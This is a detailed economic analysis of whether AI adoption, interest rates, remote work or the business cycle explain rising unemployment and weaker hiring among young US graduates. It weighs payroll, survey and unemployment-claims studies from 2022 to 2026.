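The link between interest rates and weak hiring is clearest in technology. Employment in the information sector, which includes software publishing, fell by 8.5 percent between 2023 and 2026. It had grown so fast before then that it was still only 2.0 percent below its 2019 level, the Economic Policy Institute found. The venture capital firm SignalFire estimated that the largest technology companies were hiring 25 percent fewer new graduates than in 2023, Marketplace reports. James O'Brien, a computer scientist at Berkeley, attributes this to AI, which can now write the routine code that junior developers used to learn on. But SignalFire would have found the same drop if companies were hiring less because they had hired too many people during the boom.

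Either way, technology is too small to explain the national figures. The information sector employs 2.3 percent of young graduates, so losing 8.5 percent of those jobs would remove 0.2 percent of all young graduates' jobs. The Institute's broader definition of high tech, which includes engineering services and some manufacturing, covers 10.3 percent of young graduates, and employment there has fallen by only 0.7 percent since 2023. Even if this whole group cut graduate hiring by a quarter, about 2.5 percent of each graduating class would have to look elsewhere. Ages 22 to 27 span about six classes, so one year's missing jobs would affect 0.4 percent of young graduates. Most of them would find other work within months.

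### Splitting the rise among five causes

The St. Louis Fed's *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers* (2026), by William Rodgers and Alice Kassens, is the most direct attempt to measure how much each cause contributed. They used individual records from the Current Population Survey to relate each person's employment status to their personal characteristics and to conditions in their state that month. They chose five factors from the public debate: job openings, openings that ask for AI skills, manufacturing employment, the size of the foreign-born population, and women's employment in the federal government.

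One study compares April 2023, its estimate of when the labor market was strongest, with December 2025. Unemployment rose by 3.51 percentage points among people aged 18 to 24 and by 0.63 points among those aged 25 to 64. Weaker overall demand, measured by job openings, explained most of young people's losses, and AI-related openings explained about a third of the rise in their unemployment rate.

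For recent graduates, the breakdown is as follows. The sums in the second-last row are simple additions of the five published parts.

| Change in percentage points | Unemployment rate | Employment rate | Participation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer job openings | +2.20 | −2.64 | −0.82 |
| More AI-related openings | +1.68 | −0.79 | +0.70 |
| Manufacturing contraction | −1.60 | +2.22 | +0.97 |
| Foreign-born population | −0.11 | +0.14 | +0.06 |
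| Women's federal employment | +0.01 | +0.01 | +0.02 |
| Sum of the five | +2.18 | −1.06 | +0.93 |
| Actual change | +1.98 | −3.23 | −1.58 |

Rodgers and Kassens conclude that the business cycle is the main factor and that AI adds a smaller burden, mostly for people entering the labor market. The five parts add up to almost exactly the actual rise in unemployment.

The model fits the other two columns less well. The five factors predict only a third of the fall in graduates' employment rate, and they predict that more graduates would join the labor force, but fewer did. The model is also far off for Black new entrants with no more than a high-school diploma, whose unemployment rate rose by 12.75 percentage points, compared with a predicted 4.14. That group is small, so its figure is noisy, but a good match in one column could be luck.

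Such a breakdown multiplies two numbers to get each factor's contribution. If unemployment tends to be 0.8 points higher where the openings rate is one point lower, and the openings rate has fallen by 2 points, then openings "contribute" 1.6 points. The 2-point fall is observed, but the 0.8 is a correlation across states and months, and it measures the effect of openings only if nothing else that affects unemployment changed with them.

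Taken literally, the manufacturing row means that the loss of factory jobs lowered graduate unemployment by 1.60 points, nearly as much as AI-related openings raised it. There is no obvious way for that to happen. More likely, manufacturing declined at times and in places where graduates were doing well for other reasons. The other four parts add up to 3.78 points, almost twice the actual rise. If the manufacturing estimate includes the effects of other factors, the estimates for openings and AI may too, so they can't show what percentage of the rise is due to either.

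The AI row measures demand for people who can work with AI, which does not show whether firms are using AI to replace workers. Rodgers and Kassens counted a job advertisement as AI-related if it asked for skills in one of ten groups, such as machine learning or neural networks. They interpret such advertisements as raising the bar for entry-level jobs. However, places that post many of them probably also have many technology firms, so the AI row may partly reflect the technology slump.

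Calling the first row "the business cycle" has a similar problem. Openings fall when borrowing is expensive, but they also fall when firms stop replacing juniors because of AI, when managers decide that remote staff are too hard to train, or when payroll taxes rise, as in Britain. Any AI effect that works by reducing vacancies would appear in the first row. The split is therefore good evidence that young graduates suffer from a shortage of openings, but weak evidence of what caused it.

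### The dispute over interest rates

The first version of the payroll study by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that young workers' employment in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen behind since late 2022. In response, Iscenko and Curto Millet, economists at Google, which develops and sells AI, argue that the Federal Reserve caused the gap.

Iscenko and Curto Millet point out that, in 238 million American job advertisements, postings for the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022 and began to fall sharply before ChatGPT was released. Employment fell later, because people kept leaving and firms did not replace them. By June 2023, nearly half of the decline that the payroll study had found for young software engineers and customer service workers had already happened. Iscenko and Curto Millet think it implausible that firms had reorganized their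 work around a chatbot within about six months of its release. Companies could not build ChatGPT into their own software until March 2023, and OpenAI did not release a version with security guarantees for businesses until that August.

They then argue that occupations more exposed to AI also tend to be more sensitive to interest rates. About 38 percent of workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations are in information, finance and insurance, or professional and technical services, which they regard as the sectors most sensitive to the cost of capital. In the least exposed fifth, the share is less than 2 percent. They also found that advertisements for junior and senior posts in exposed occupations had fallen roughly in parallel since 2022, and that the junior ones had stabilized sooner. If AI were replacing beginners, junior posts should have fallen more. The ageing effect explained earlier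 could still make young workers' employment fall faster when all hiring slows.

The timing of the 2022 slowdown is strong evidence against AI as the cause, but weaker evidence that interest rates caused it. Job openings across the economy also peaked in March 2022, at 7.5 percent of jobs, according to figures Irwin charts. By the end of that month the Federal Reserve had raised rates only once, by a quarter of a point. Firms rarely reorganize hiring within weeks of a small increase, though investors had been expecting a series of increases. The end of an unsustainable hiring boom would explain the timing equally well.

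Their second piece of evidence is that advertisements for exposed occupations also fell more than others in early 2020, when generative AI could not have been responsible. But the Federal Reserve was cutting rates then, so higher rates do not explain that drop. It shows only that hiring in those occupations swings widely with the economy.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) replied in February with a direct test in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*. They compared AI exposure scores with 2020 estimates by Gregor Zens and colleagues of how strongly employment in each occupation responds to interest rates. Occupations more exposed to AI were less sensitive to interest rates on average. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to rates and hardly exposed to AI. They also split occupations at the median sensitivity to rates. In both halves, young people's employment fell more than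 average in the occupations most exposed to AI.

Iscenko and Curto Millet cite the same study by Zens and colleagues for the opposite conclusion, because it found that workers in easily automated tasks suffer more when rates rise. The two readings can be reconciled because, in research from before generative AI, easily automated work mostly meant routine work, much of it in factories and back offices, while the newer AI scores are highest for jobs such as programming and writing. The data favor the reply on this point, though Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge two weaknesses. The interest-rate estimates cover broader groups of occupations than the AI scores do, and they describe workers of all ages, although hiring of young workers may respond differently.

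The Google economists can also cite Frank and colleagues' finding, mentioned earlier, that ChatGPT's apparent effect on unemployment risk disappeared once interest rates were taken into account. But Frank and colleagues warn against treating the link with rates as causal, since the Federal Reserve raises rates when the labor market is strong. The period also includes only one large rate increase, so a regression has little data to separate the effect of high rates from that of ChatGPT.

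In their reply, Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated their estimate while comparing only people in the same firm and the same month, which removes the effect of borrowing costs on the firm as a whole. With this comparison, the decline for young workers in exposed jobs becomes statistically significant only in 2024, and they accept that something other than AI caused at least part of the earlier decline. The later decline has grown from 13 percent in data up to July 2025 to about 16 percent by October. Their payroll estimates of August 2026 also control for interest rates.

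Comparing jobs within the same firm does not remove every effect of interest rates. A software company short of money may cancel a new product and not hire the junior developers it would have needed, while keeping its payroll clerks and receptionists. The comparison can also leave the ageing effect in place. Still, a reader who had worked on a similar British study reported, in a comment on the newsletter version of Iscenko and Curto Millet's article, that hiring there had fallen more in jobs exposed to AI even after controlling for the firm.

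The two sides now disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Neither attributes the collapse in hiring in 2022 and early 2023 to AI alone. They still disagree about 2024 and later, when interest rates had stopped rising.

### Did graduates recover when rates fell?

The interest rate rises of 2022 came too late to have started young graduates' loss of advantage over other workers. The Federal Reserve had also raised rates earlier, from near zero in December 2015 to between 2.25 and 2.50 percent in December 2018, but hiring strengthened anyway, and in 2019 the hires rate was at its highest since 2007. Young graduates lost their advantage during this period of strong hiring.

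Young graduates' unemployment in the boom of 2022 is also hard to explain by weak hiring. Apart from the rehiring of mid-2020, the hires rate was the highest since records began at the start of the century. If a lack of openings had taken away young graduates' advantage, they should have regained it. Instead their unemployment rate was half a percentage point above the general rate, a wider gap than in 2019. Weak hiring can explain a good part of the rise in their unemployment since 2023, but not why they do worse than the average worker in both strong and weak job markets.

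Rate cuts offer a second test of how much interest rates matter. The Federal Reserve began cutting in September 2024 and had lowered rates by 1.75 percentage points by the end of 2025, according to Bankrate's *Fed’s interest rate history*. The next table shows the target range at the end of each quarter and the New York Fed's unemployment rate for young graduates, including figures reported by Marketplace (2024) and Quartz (2026).

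| | Federal Reserve's target range | Young graduates' unemployment rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2023 | 5.25–5.50% | 4.8% |
| Third quarter of 2024 | 4.75–5.00% | 5.3% |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 4.00–4.25% | 5.3% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 3.50–3.75% | 5.7% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 3.50–3.75% | 5.7% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 3.75–4.00% | 5.2% |

Graduate unemployment rose for more than a year after interest-rate cuts began and improved only in the middle of 2026. The interest-rate explanation could still be right, even though this does not look like a simple response to cheaper borrowing. Rate changes usually take a year or more to affect employment, so the cuts of late 2024 and 2025 should have begun to help at about the time unemployment improved. Those cuts also reversed only about a third of the earlier rate increase. And the central bank cuts rates partly because the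 job market is weakening, so low rates and high unemployment would appear together even if the cuts were working.

The autumn figures are mixed. Irwin reports that job openings rose in October 2026 by 162,000 in finance and insurance and by 108,000 in professional and business services. AI might have been expected to reduce hiring permanently in these white-collar fields, so a revival there would favor a cyclical explanation. But the hires rate did not change, and one month of openings is weak evidence. Rainey (2026) reports in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that the economy lost 6,000 jobs in November, when analysts had expected a gain of around 90,000. The unemployment rate fell because people left the labor force.

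Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics, whom Rainey quotes, thinks the economy is at or near full employment and firms cannot hire because few people are available. The labor force shrank by a million in a year, so this may well be true of nursing or construction. But it does not fit young graduates well, because more than 5% of those in the labor force were looking for work that summer.

With inflation still high, the Federal Reserve changed direction and voted 12–0 on September 16 to raise rates again (Federal Reserve, 2026). Two officials wanted a further increase in October, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Holds Target Range at 3.75% to 4% in 10-2 Vote* (2026). If Iscenko and Curto Millet are right about which sectors depend most on the cost of capital, openings for graduates in information, finance and professional services should shrink again during 2027, whatever happens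 to the use of AI there.

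## What do payroll records show about jobs exposed to AI?

Both sides of the interest-rate dispute accept that AI did not cause the whole hiring slump of 2022 and 2023, so the case for an AI effect depends mostly on what has happened since. The strongest evidence for such an effect is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, a payroll study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford. They first published it in August 2025, and the latest version, from August 2026, has data to June 2026. They found that jobs for people aged 22 to 25 have declined in the occupations most exposed to AI and increased in other occupations.

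### The ADP records

ADP runs the payroll of firms that employ more than 26 million Americans. The study uses the firms that appear in ADP's records every month from January 2021 to June 2026, and counts only full-time workers under 70. These firms employ 3.5 to 5 million people a month. The main regression estimates come from a smaller panel of firms present since January 2018, which also covers the years before the pandemic.

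ADP assigns each of its roughly 7,000 job titles to an official occupation. Brynjolfsson and colleagues rank the occupations by the exposure scores from *GPTs are GPTs* and divide them into fifths. The most exposed fifth includes customer service representatives, accountants, software developers, receptionists and bank tellers. The next fifth includes lawyers, financial analysts and graphic designers, and the middle fifth includes nurses, schoolteachers and truck drivers. Plumbers, housekeepers and warehouse laborers are in the least exposed fifth.

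Payroll records are useful because they cover so many workers. In *The Evidence That AI Is Destroying Jobs For Young People*, Chandar told Thompson that an earlier analysis of the Current Population Survey had found no major disruption in jobs exposed to AI, but that the survey is too small to study a group such as young software engineers separately. In a typical month, the survey reaches 23 to 48 software developers aged 22 to 25.

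The records are confidential, so other researchers cannot rerun the analysis. ADP helps fund the Stanford lab where the economists work. It may review the paper, but only to prevent the release of confidential information.

### How an 11 percent fall becomes a 19 percent shortfall

The headline figure compares the two most exposed fifths of occupations with the other three.

| Employment of 22-to-25-year-olds | November 2022 | June 2026 |
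|---|---|---|
| Two most exposed fifths | 100 | 89 |
| Three least exposed fifths | 100 | 110 |

If young people's employment in the exposed occupations had kept pace with the rest, it would now be at 110. It is at 89, which is 19 percent lower.

The two most exposed fifths of occupations employed 57 percent of workers aged 22 to 25 in November 2022. Young workers' employment in those occupations then fell by 11 percent, which lowered total employment at that age by about 6 percentage points. Growth in other occupations added back about 4 points. As a result, the number of 22-to-25-year-olds on these payrolls fell by 1.9 percent, while employment at all ages rose by about 6 percent. Some of the growth in less exposed jobs probably came from people who would otherwise have taken exposed ones, so the 11 percent fall is not a count of jobs lost to young workers overall.

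The shortfall was 15 percent in July 2025 and widened by about 4 points over the next eleven months. That is no faster than before, since it had taken 32 months to reach 15 percent. Business use of AI was spreading quickly during that last year, so an effect that grew with adoption should have sped up. The declines in exposed jobs had deepened further by October 2026, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard*, which updates the results every month.

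Among young workers, 65 percent of women and 51 percent of men work in the two fifths of jobs most exposed to AI. Over the past year, the number of young women employed fell by 5.4 percent in the most exposed fifth, but it also fell by 3.6 percent in the least exposed fifth, so their recent job losses are less specific to AI than the headline suggests.

Employment growth differs much less by AI exposure among experienced workers than among young ones. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew 18 percentage points less in the fifth of jobs most exposed to AI than in the least exposed fifth. The gap was 5 points at ages 26 to 30 and 1 point at ages 31 to 34, and neither is statistically distinguishable from zero. Among people aged 35 to 49, employment in the two most exposed fifths grew by about 10 percent. A collapse in demand for accounting or software should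 have hurt 40-year-old accountants and programmers too.

A general hiring slowdown could produce the same gap through the ageing effect explained earlier. But the gap also appears in jobs that do not require a degree and among 18-to-21-year-olds, although the figures for that age group are volatile.

### Fewer hires, mostly where AI does the task itself

Young people's employment has fallen more in occupations highly exposed to AI than in less exposed ones because hiring slowed more there. Since 2022, both hiring and separations have slowed at every age and level of exposure. Young people's separations slowed at least as much in highly exposed occupations as in barely exposed ones, so dismissals cannot explain the gap. The slower hiring is only weak evidence that AI is the cause, since remote work and expensive borrowing would also make firms hire fewer beginners.

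The kind of AI use is more telling. Brynjolfsson and colleagues ran a regression that included total AI use and the Anthropic index's separate scores for automated use, such as having Claude format a document, and collaborative use, such as refining a marketing plan with it. When an occupation's automation score was one standard deviation higher, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds grew by about 10 points less. The difference was 4 points at ages 26 to 30 and close to zero for older workers. Collaborative use had no clear relationship with young people's employment, but it was associated with about 2 points faster growth for people aged 41 to 49.

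This is the study's best evidence pointing to AI in particular, because neither interest rates nor remote work would obviously affect only jobs whose tasks people hand over to a chatbot. But the regression did not control for education or remote work. The jobs with the most automated AI use also include receptionists, accountants and customer service representatives, whose routine work companies have long tried to automate with older software.

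Geographic differences are weaker evidence of an effect from AI. Young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of jobs fell most, by about 19 percent, in the states where people use Claude most. It also fell much more in the West (21 percent) than in the South (7 percent), but the technology industry, which had its own slump, is concentrated in the West.

Pay has barely changed. Starting salaries for young people show no clear relationship with exposure to AI, which may mean that employers would rather hire fewer people than offer lower pay. The records include only base pay, so they would not show a cut in bonuses or shares.

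### What remains after each control

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested other explanations by comparing occupations that are alike in some other respect. The table gives the difference in employment growth between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations for ages 22 to 25. A value of −0.179 means employment grew 17.9 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth. The ranges are calculated from the published standard errors.

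| Control added | Estimate | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.179 | −0.25 to −0.11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −0.178 | −0.26 to −0.10 |
| Remote work | −0.152 | −0.24 to −0.06 |
| Share of workers with a college degree | −0.091 | −0.19 to +0.01 |
| All three | −0.080 | −0.19 to +0.03 |

Controlling for interest rates does not change the gap, in line with the February note by Brynjolfsson and colleagues. This test may miss how the 2022 rate increases affected office work, because its scores for interest-rate sensitivity come from rate changes before 2020 and mostly reflect how manufacturing and construction respond. Controlling for remote work removes about 15 percent of the gap, and controlling for the share of graduates removes half.

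With all three controls, the estimate is no longer statistically significant. It could be zero or as large as the estimate without controls. In the panel of firms present since 2021, the gap shrinks further, from −0.193 to −0.051.

The technology slump explains little of the fall in young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations. In the 2021 panel, leaving out every computer occupation changes the estimate from −0.193 to −0.190, and leaving out technology firms changes it to −0.166. Employment in this group also falls under five other measures of exposure, by 10 to 13 percent.

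### Two readings of the education control

The halving of the estimate, from −0.179 to −0.091, matters most for young graduates. The true figure is probably closer to −0.091 if graduates' jobs suffered for a reason separate from AI, and closer to −0.179 if the share of graduates in a job mainly indicates how much the job relies on written knowledge, which language models reproduce well.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues split occupations by the share of workers with a degree. In those where at most 30 percent have one, young people's employment rose in the least exposed jobs and fell in the most exposed, and the same pattern held for workers up to age 30. Education alone does not easily explain this, because most bank tellers and receptionists, whose jobs are exposed to AI, do not have degrees.

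In occupations where at least 70 percent of workers have a degree, young people's employment fell overall, and exposure to AI made much less difference. This counts against the AI explanation, since most young graduates hope to get these jobs. The result is not decisive, because none of these occupations is in the least exposed fifth, so the comparison covers a narrower range of exposure. If AI affects all of them, comparing them would show little difference.

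They also tested the idea about written knowledge directly. They had a language model rate 7,514 job titles from 1 to 10 for how much each relies on codified knowledge, which people learn from textbooks and written procedures, and on tacit knowledge, which they acquire through practice. Young people's employment grew more slowly in jobs high in codified knowledge, and older workers' employment grew faster in jobs high in tacit knowledge. But the result for young people was no longer statistically significant after controlling for the share of graduates, so the ratings don't show which interpretation is right.

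### A decline that began in 2020

In the panel that starts in 2018, employment in exposed jobs was falling relative to less exposed jobs long before ChatGPT. Young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of jobs, relative to the least exposed fifth, rose to about 13 points above its 2018–19 level by the middle of 2020. Firms had cut hiring less in office jobs than in in-person jobs. By June 2026, this relative employment had fallen about 30 points from that peak.

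By November 2022, exposed jobs had fallen back to roughly their pre-pandemic level. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that the decline should have stopped there if it had only been the end of a boom. But it continued for more than three years, even after interest rates had peaked and begun to fall, and left exposed jobs about 17 points below their pre-pandemic level.

This is a good argument against a fading boom as the explanation, but it does not show that anything changed when ChatGPT appeared. The decline averaged 0.45 points a month up to November 2022 (13 points in about 29 months) and 0.40 points a month afterwards (17 points in 43 months), so on average it was no faster after the release. The end of the boom may have caused the first part of the decline and AI the second, with little gap between them, or a single lasting change that began in 2020 may account for most of both.

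Brynjolfsson and colleagues think the length of the decline makes lasting changes affecting young workers a more likely cause than temporary ones. Besides AI, they list remote work and pandemic damage to education as possible causes. The timing of the decline fits remote work best, but controlling for remote work removes only a small part of the gap.

### The disagreement over remote work

Lambert and Schindler studied hires and job advertisements in four countries and found that the apparent AI effect mostly disappears when the regression also includes remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied the same method to the ADP records, using the same measure of remote work. They estimated how much beginners' share of new hires had changed since 2019, in percentage points per standard deviation of exposure.

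| ADP records, change since 2019 | 2018 | 2022 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, alone | −0.43 | −0.48 | −0.76 | −1.06 |
| Remote work, alone | −0.15 | −0.18 | −0.31 | −0.32 |
| AI, both entered | −0.59 | −0.64 | −0.98 | −1.52 |
| Remote work, both entered | +0.20 | +0.20 | +0.28 | +0.59 |

When the regression includes both AI and remote work, the AI estimate grows and the remote-work estimate turns positive, which is the reverse of Lambert and Schindler's result.

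Since the method is the same, the difference must come from the data. Lambert and Schindler's hires come mainly from online profiles, while the ADP records cover full-time staff at firms that have used ADP's payroll service for years. Lambert and Schindler also define beginners by the seniority of the position, whereas Brynjolfsson and colleagues use the worker's age. If a firm fills the same junior post with a 28-year-old instead of a 23-year-old, beginners' share falls when measured by age but not when measured by seniority. Both results could therefore be correct if remote work shifted firms towards senior posts and something linked to AI made them choose older people for junior ones, though neither team has tested this.

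Starting from 2019 also enlarges the AI estimate. The 2018 column shows that 2019 was an unusually good year for beginners in exposed occupations. Measured from 2018, the AI estimate for 2025 would be about −0.9 instead of −1.5. But the 2018 and 2022 figures are nearly the same, so almost all of the decline since 2018 came after 2022, which is consistent with an AI effect.

Among jobs that people cannot do from home, young people's employment also grew more slowly in occupations more exposed to AI, such as bank tellers, receptionists and file clerks. Remote work is very unlikely to have directly reduced hiring for those jobs. However, they are a small and unusual group, and employers already had reasons to cut jobs in bank branches and filing rooms before language models existed.

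Remote work and AI may not be fully separable causes. The Harvard economist David Deming accepts that junior hiring began its relative decline in early 2022, before ChatGPT. In Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, he argues that the pandemic broke junior office jobs into separate tasks in a form that machines could read. If he is right, remote work and AI are partly stages of one process, and a regression cannot divide the losses exactly between them.

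### The estimate within firms has shrunk

The first version of the study had a headline estimate of a 13 percent relative decline in employment for young workers in the most exposed jobs, based on comparing jobs within the same firm. The November 2025 version raised this estimate to 16 percent.

The August 2026 version gives this comparison less prominence and leads with the simpler 19 percent figure, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues prefer because it needs no modeling choices. The within-firm estimate has also become less robust. After they improved how they match ADP's job codes to exposure scores and filled in more of the missing codes, the decline in the most exposed fifth is about 5 percent and no longer statistically significant under the first version's rules for choosing firms. An appendix gives the comparable figure in the first version as about 11 percent, slightly below that version's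 headline figure.

With looser rules that admit more firms, the decline is about 7 percent in the most exposed fifth and 11 percent in the second most exposed fifth, and both are significant. The second group has the larger decline under every set of rules tested, so job losses do not simply increase with exposure. Both declines are well below the headline 19 percent, partly because they are measured against the least exposed fifth within the same firm. This suggests that some of the headline gap comes from differences between the firms where young people work, which could include firms that cut all kinds of hiring because of AI.

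Filling in the missing codes also changes the simple figures. Young people's employment in the most exposed fifth fell by 12 percent with the codes filled in, and by 8 percent without them.

### Jobs in an occupation are not graduates out of work

The study measures employment by occupation, and its results cannot be converted into an unemployment rate for young graduates. It groups workers by age and job but not by education, so a 23-year-old customer service representative who left education at 18 counts the same as a 23-year-old accountant. Graduates who never found a job do not appear in the data, and those who settled for full-time warehouse work add to the growth in less exposed occupations.

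Exposed jobs can therefore shrink without a matching rise in graduate unemployment. Fairlie and Wu found that unemployment among recent graduates in the summer of 2026 had not risen significantly relative to that of older graduates or young people without degrees.

The firms in the panel are also unusual because they all survived for at least five years and their total employment grew by 6.3 percent between November 2022 and June 2026, twice the national rate. The main panel excludes new firms, so any jobs that moved to them would look like losses. The gap between exposed and other jobs is considerably smaller in the American Community Survey, which covers the whole country.

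Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, call their results "descriptive patterns, not causal estimates". They think AI may be playing a meaningful role but that no single study can establish this. Comparing ADP's clients that adopted AI with those that did not would be a more direct test, but ADP removes the firms' names before the researchers see the records, so they cannot tell which firms adopted it.

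## Why do other data show a smaller AI effect, or none?

The payroll study found that young people's employment in jobs exposed to AI is 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with other jobs. Most other sources show a smaller gap, and some show none. Many of them measure something different, such as layoffs, which don't include cases where firms have stopped hiring beginners. But the payroll records also differ from a national survey when both measure the same thing over the same years.

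### The same comparison in a national survey

Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated their calculation for 2022 to 2024 with the American Community Survey, a large Census Bureau survey. In the payroll records, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds grew 13.2 percentage points less in the most exposed jobs than in the least exposed. In the survey it grew 2.2 points less, with a margin of error from 5.5 points less to 1.1 points more. That range includes no gap at all, but not one as large as the payroll gap. Chance does not easily explain the discrepancy, because the two ranges would not overlap even if the payroll figure had a margin of about 7 points, like the estimate for the full period.

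Most of the discrepancy comes from education, health care and public administration, according to Brynjolfsson's (2026) summary of the results. Many young graduates work in those sectors, so the discrepancy matters more for them than for young workers in general. Part of it also comes from the Census Bureau's recent revision of the survey's weights, which set how many Americans each respondent represents.

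The payroll panel also has proportionally more manufacturing and wholesale firms, and fewer shops, restaurants and hotels, than the country as a whole. This can widen the gap between exposed and other jobs even if exposed jobs are doing equally badly everywhere. Suppose young people's employment in exposed jobs fell by 8 percent both in the panel and nationally, while their employment in other jobs grew by 5 percent in the panel but fell by 6 percent nationally. The gap would be 13 points in the panel and 2 points nationally, even though the panel measured the fall in exposed jobs accurately, because its other jobs were not representative of the country.

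The monthly CPS household survey also shows a modest decline. Using twelve-month averages, Tyler Atkinson and Shane Yamco of the Dallas Fed found that the share of people aged 20 to 24 working in the most exposed third of occupations fell from 16.4 percent in November 2022 to 15.5 percent in September 2025, a relative drop of 5 to 6 percent. Workers aged 25 to 55 saw no such decline. The share of young people who found a job in an exposed occupation within a month of joining the labor force has fallen by more than 3 percentage points since its peak in November 2023, while the share for the least exposed occupations held steady. Past business cycles did not produce this pattern, which suggests that weak hiring is not the only cause.

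An effect that is serious for beginners can be negligible in the national unemployment rate. Atkinson and Yamco calculate that even if everyone missing from the jobs exposed to AI had become unemployed, the national rate would be only 0.1 percentage points higher. But people aged 20 to 24 make up about 9 percent of the labor force, so the same loss would raise their unemployment rate by roughly one percentage point.

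### The class of 2026

Fairlie and Wu chose the summer of 2026 because far more firms used AI by then, so an effect too small to find in 2024 might have become visible. Firms often respond to new technology by hiring fewer people before they dismiss anyone, and most graduates look for their first job in the same few months. The class of 2026 could therefore be the first to enter a job market that AI had changed.

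One analysis of CPS records compared unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 25 in June, July and August 2026 with the same months in the four previous years. The rate rose in June and began to ease in July and August, as usual, and it was not significantly higher than in earlier summers. A wider measure, which also counts graduates who want a job but are not searching, did not rise significantly either.

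They then compared recent graduates with older graduates, who have the same qualification but more experience, and with young people without degrees. A problem specific to new graduates should have appeared in both comparisons, but it appeared in neither. These comparisons would miss an AI effect that also reached young people without degrees, such as customer service staff.

Fairlie and Wu's study could easily have missed a moderate effect. If the survey reaches about 1,800 different graduates of this kind each summer, and 7 percent of them are unemployed, the margin of error on a change between two summers is about plus or minus 1.7 percentage points. That is larger than the 1.3-point rise in young graduates' unemployment since July 2023. The result rules out the kind of spike that some business leaders had predicted for 2026, but it is only weak evidence against a rise of half a point.

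Fairlie and Wu's last test related unemployment in 2026 to how exposed each occupation was to AI and how easily people could do the work from home. They found some evidence of a link with remote work but reported none for AI. The survey classifies unemployed people by their last job, which would tend to hide both effects, so the missing AI link is only weak evidence that AI had no effect. The remote-work link is somewhat more credible because it appeared anyway. Fairlie and Wu describe all their results as patterns rather than estimates of cause.

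### People who lost their jobs

Unemployment benefit records include few new graduates, but they can show whether people already in exposed jobs are losing them.

Frank and colleagues (revised October 19, 2026) used monthly state records from January 2015 to October 2025 to estimate the chance that a worker in each of 22 broad occupational groups was drawing unemployment benefits. This risk is normally 20 to 80 percent lower in occupations exposed to AI than in others such as construction. The gap grew in 2020 and 2021, when office staff could work from home. It began to shrink sharply in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release, and disappeared in some quarters between 2023 and 2025. After the release, the risk in exposed occupations levelled off. Frank and colleagues argue that it should have kept rising if a spreading technology were the cause.

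The early start is strong evidence that something other than AI began the deterioration. The deterioration may partly have been a return to normal, since claims in every kind of occupation were at a low point in early 2022. The levelling-off is weaker evidence against an AI effect, because avoiding hiring or merging roles doesn't produce benefit claims. The payroll study found that AI-exposed jobs lost young people through reduced hiring rather than dismissals. A policy brief from SIEPR, a Stanford economics institute, similarly reports that human resources executives see AI's effects mainly where firms merge roles or avoid hiring.

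In *Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California*, Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues (2026) compared new claims up to May 2026 from the quarter of occupations most exposed to AI with those from the rest. Statewide, the two groups' claims moved roughly in parallel. The exposed occupations' share of claims rose from 27.8 percent in 2017–19 to 30.3 percent in 2023–25, but Hyman and colleagues do not consider the increase statistically significant.

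Among people with degrees, however, claims from highly exposed jobs rose. Monthly claims from bachelor's degree holders went from about 13,000 in November 2022 to more than 22,000 in July 2023, and were still around 16,000 in May 2026. Claims from graduates in barely exposed jobs rose less. In the San Francisco Bay Area, claims from highly exposed occupations increased by more than 50 percent after ChatGPT's release and stayed elevated.

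The peak probably came too early for AI to have caused it, since few American firms were using AI by then. Technology companies were also laying off people they had hired during the pandemic, and the average AI exposure of Bay Area claimants had begun to rise several months before ChatGPT was released. Hyman and colleagues find the high level of claims in 2025 and 2026 harder to explain without AI, but they accept that they cannot establish the cause from their data.

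One test of whether benefit claims would reveal layoffs caused by AI used six large employers that had publicly blamed AI for mass layoffs. Claims from workers at those firms jumped from around 100 a week to several times that when the layoffs took effect. This confirms that mass layoffs show up in claims data, but any other mass layoff would have caused the same jump, and a company may prefer to blame AI rather than overhiring.

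The two studies conflict less than their summaries suggest. Frank and colleagues also found that the risk for computer and mathematical occupations increased after ChatGPT's release in a few states, including California and Washington. Hyman and colleagues found no rise specific to younger claimants, but they expected none, because young workers are less likely to claim.

### Does the subject of the degree matter?

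If AI is reducing demand for graduates, unemployment should have risen most among those with the degrees most exposed to AI. Raderman tested this by comparing unemployment by college major in 2023 with the average for 2017 and 2018. Among exposed majors, unemployment rose in computer science, computer engineering and chemistry but fell in mathematics, accounting and business analytics. Four of the ten majors with the largest improvements were in engineering.

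The test stops in 2023, when few firms used AI, so it can't show what has happened since. It does show that computer science is a poor guide to other subjects exposed to AI, which is useful because news reports often use programmers as their example.

*Graduating Into Disruption* (Orr, Tucker and Warren, 2026), a newer study by major, reaches the opposite conclusion. It scores each major by the AI exposure of the jobs its graduates usually took before language models were available. If half of a major's graduates became developers, with a score of 0.8, and half became teachers, with a score of 0.4, the major would score 0.6. Because the scores are based on these earlier jobs, they don't change if AI pushes graduates into other work. The study then tracks employment and earnings in a Census Bureau data set on graduates' outcomes. According to the Census Bureau's summary, among new graduates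 with the most exposed majors, employment initially fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13 percent, partly because these graduates moved into lower-paying sectors.

These figures deserve more weight than Raderman's for the period since 2022, because they measure what happened to new graduates and include those who found no job. But the most exposed majors probably include computer science, whose graduates faced a technology slump and competition from unusually large graduating classes. The results would be more convincing if the losses were as large among exposed majors outside computing.

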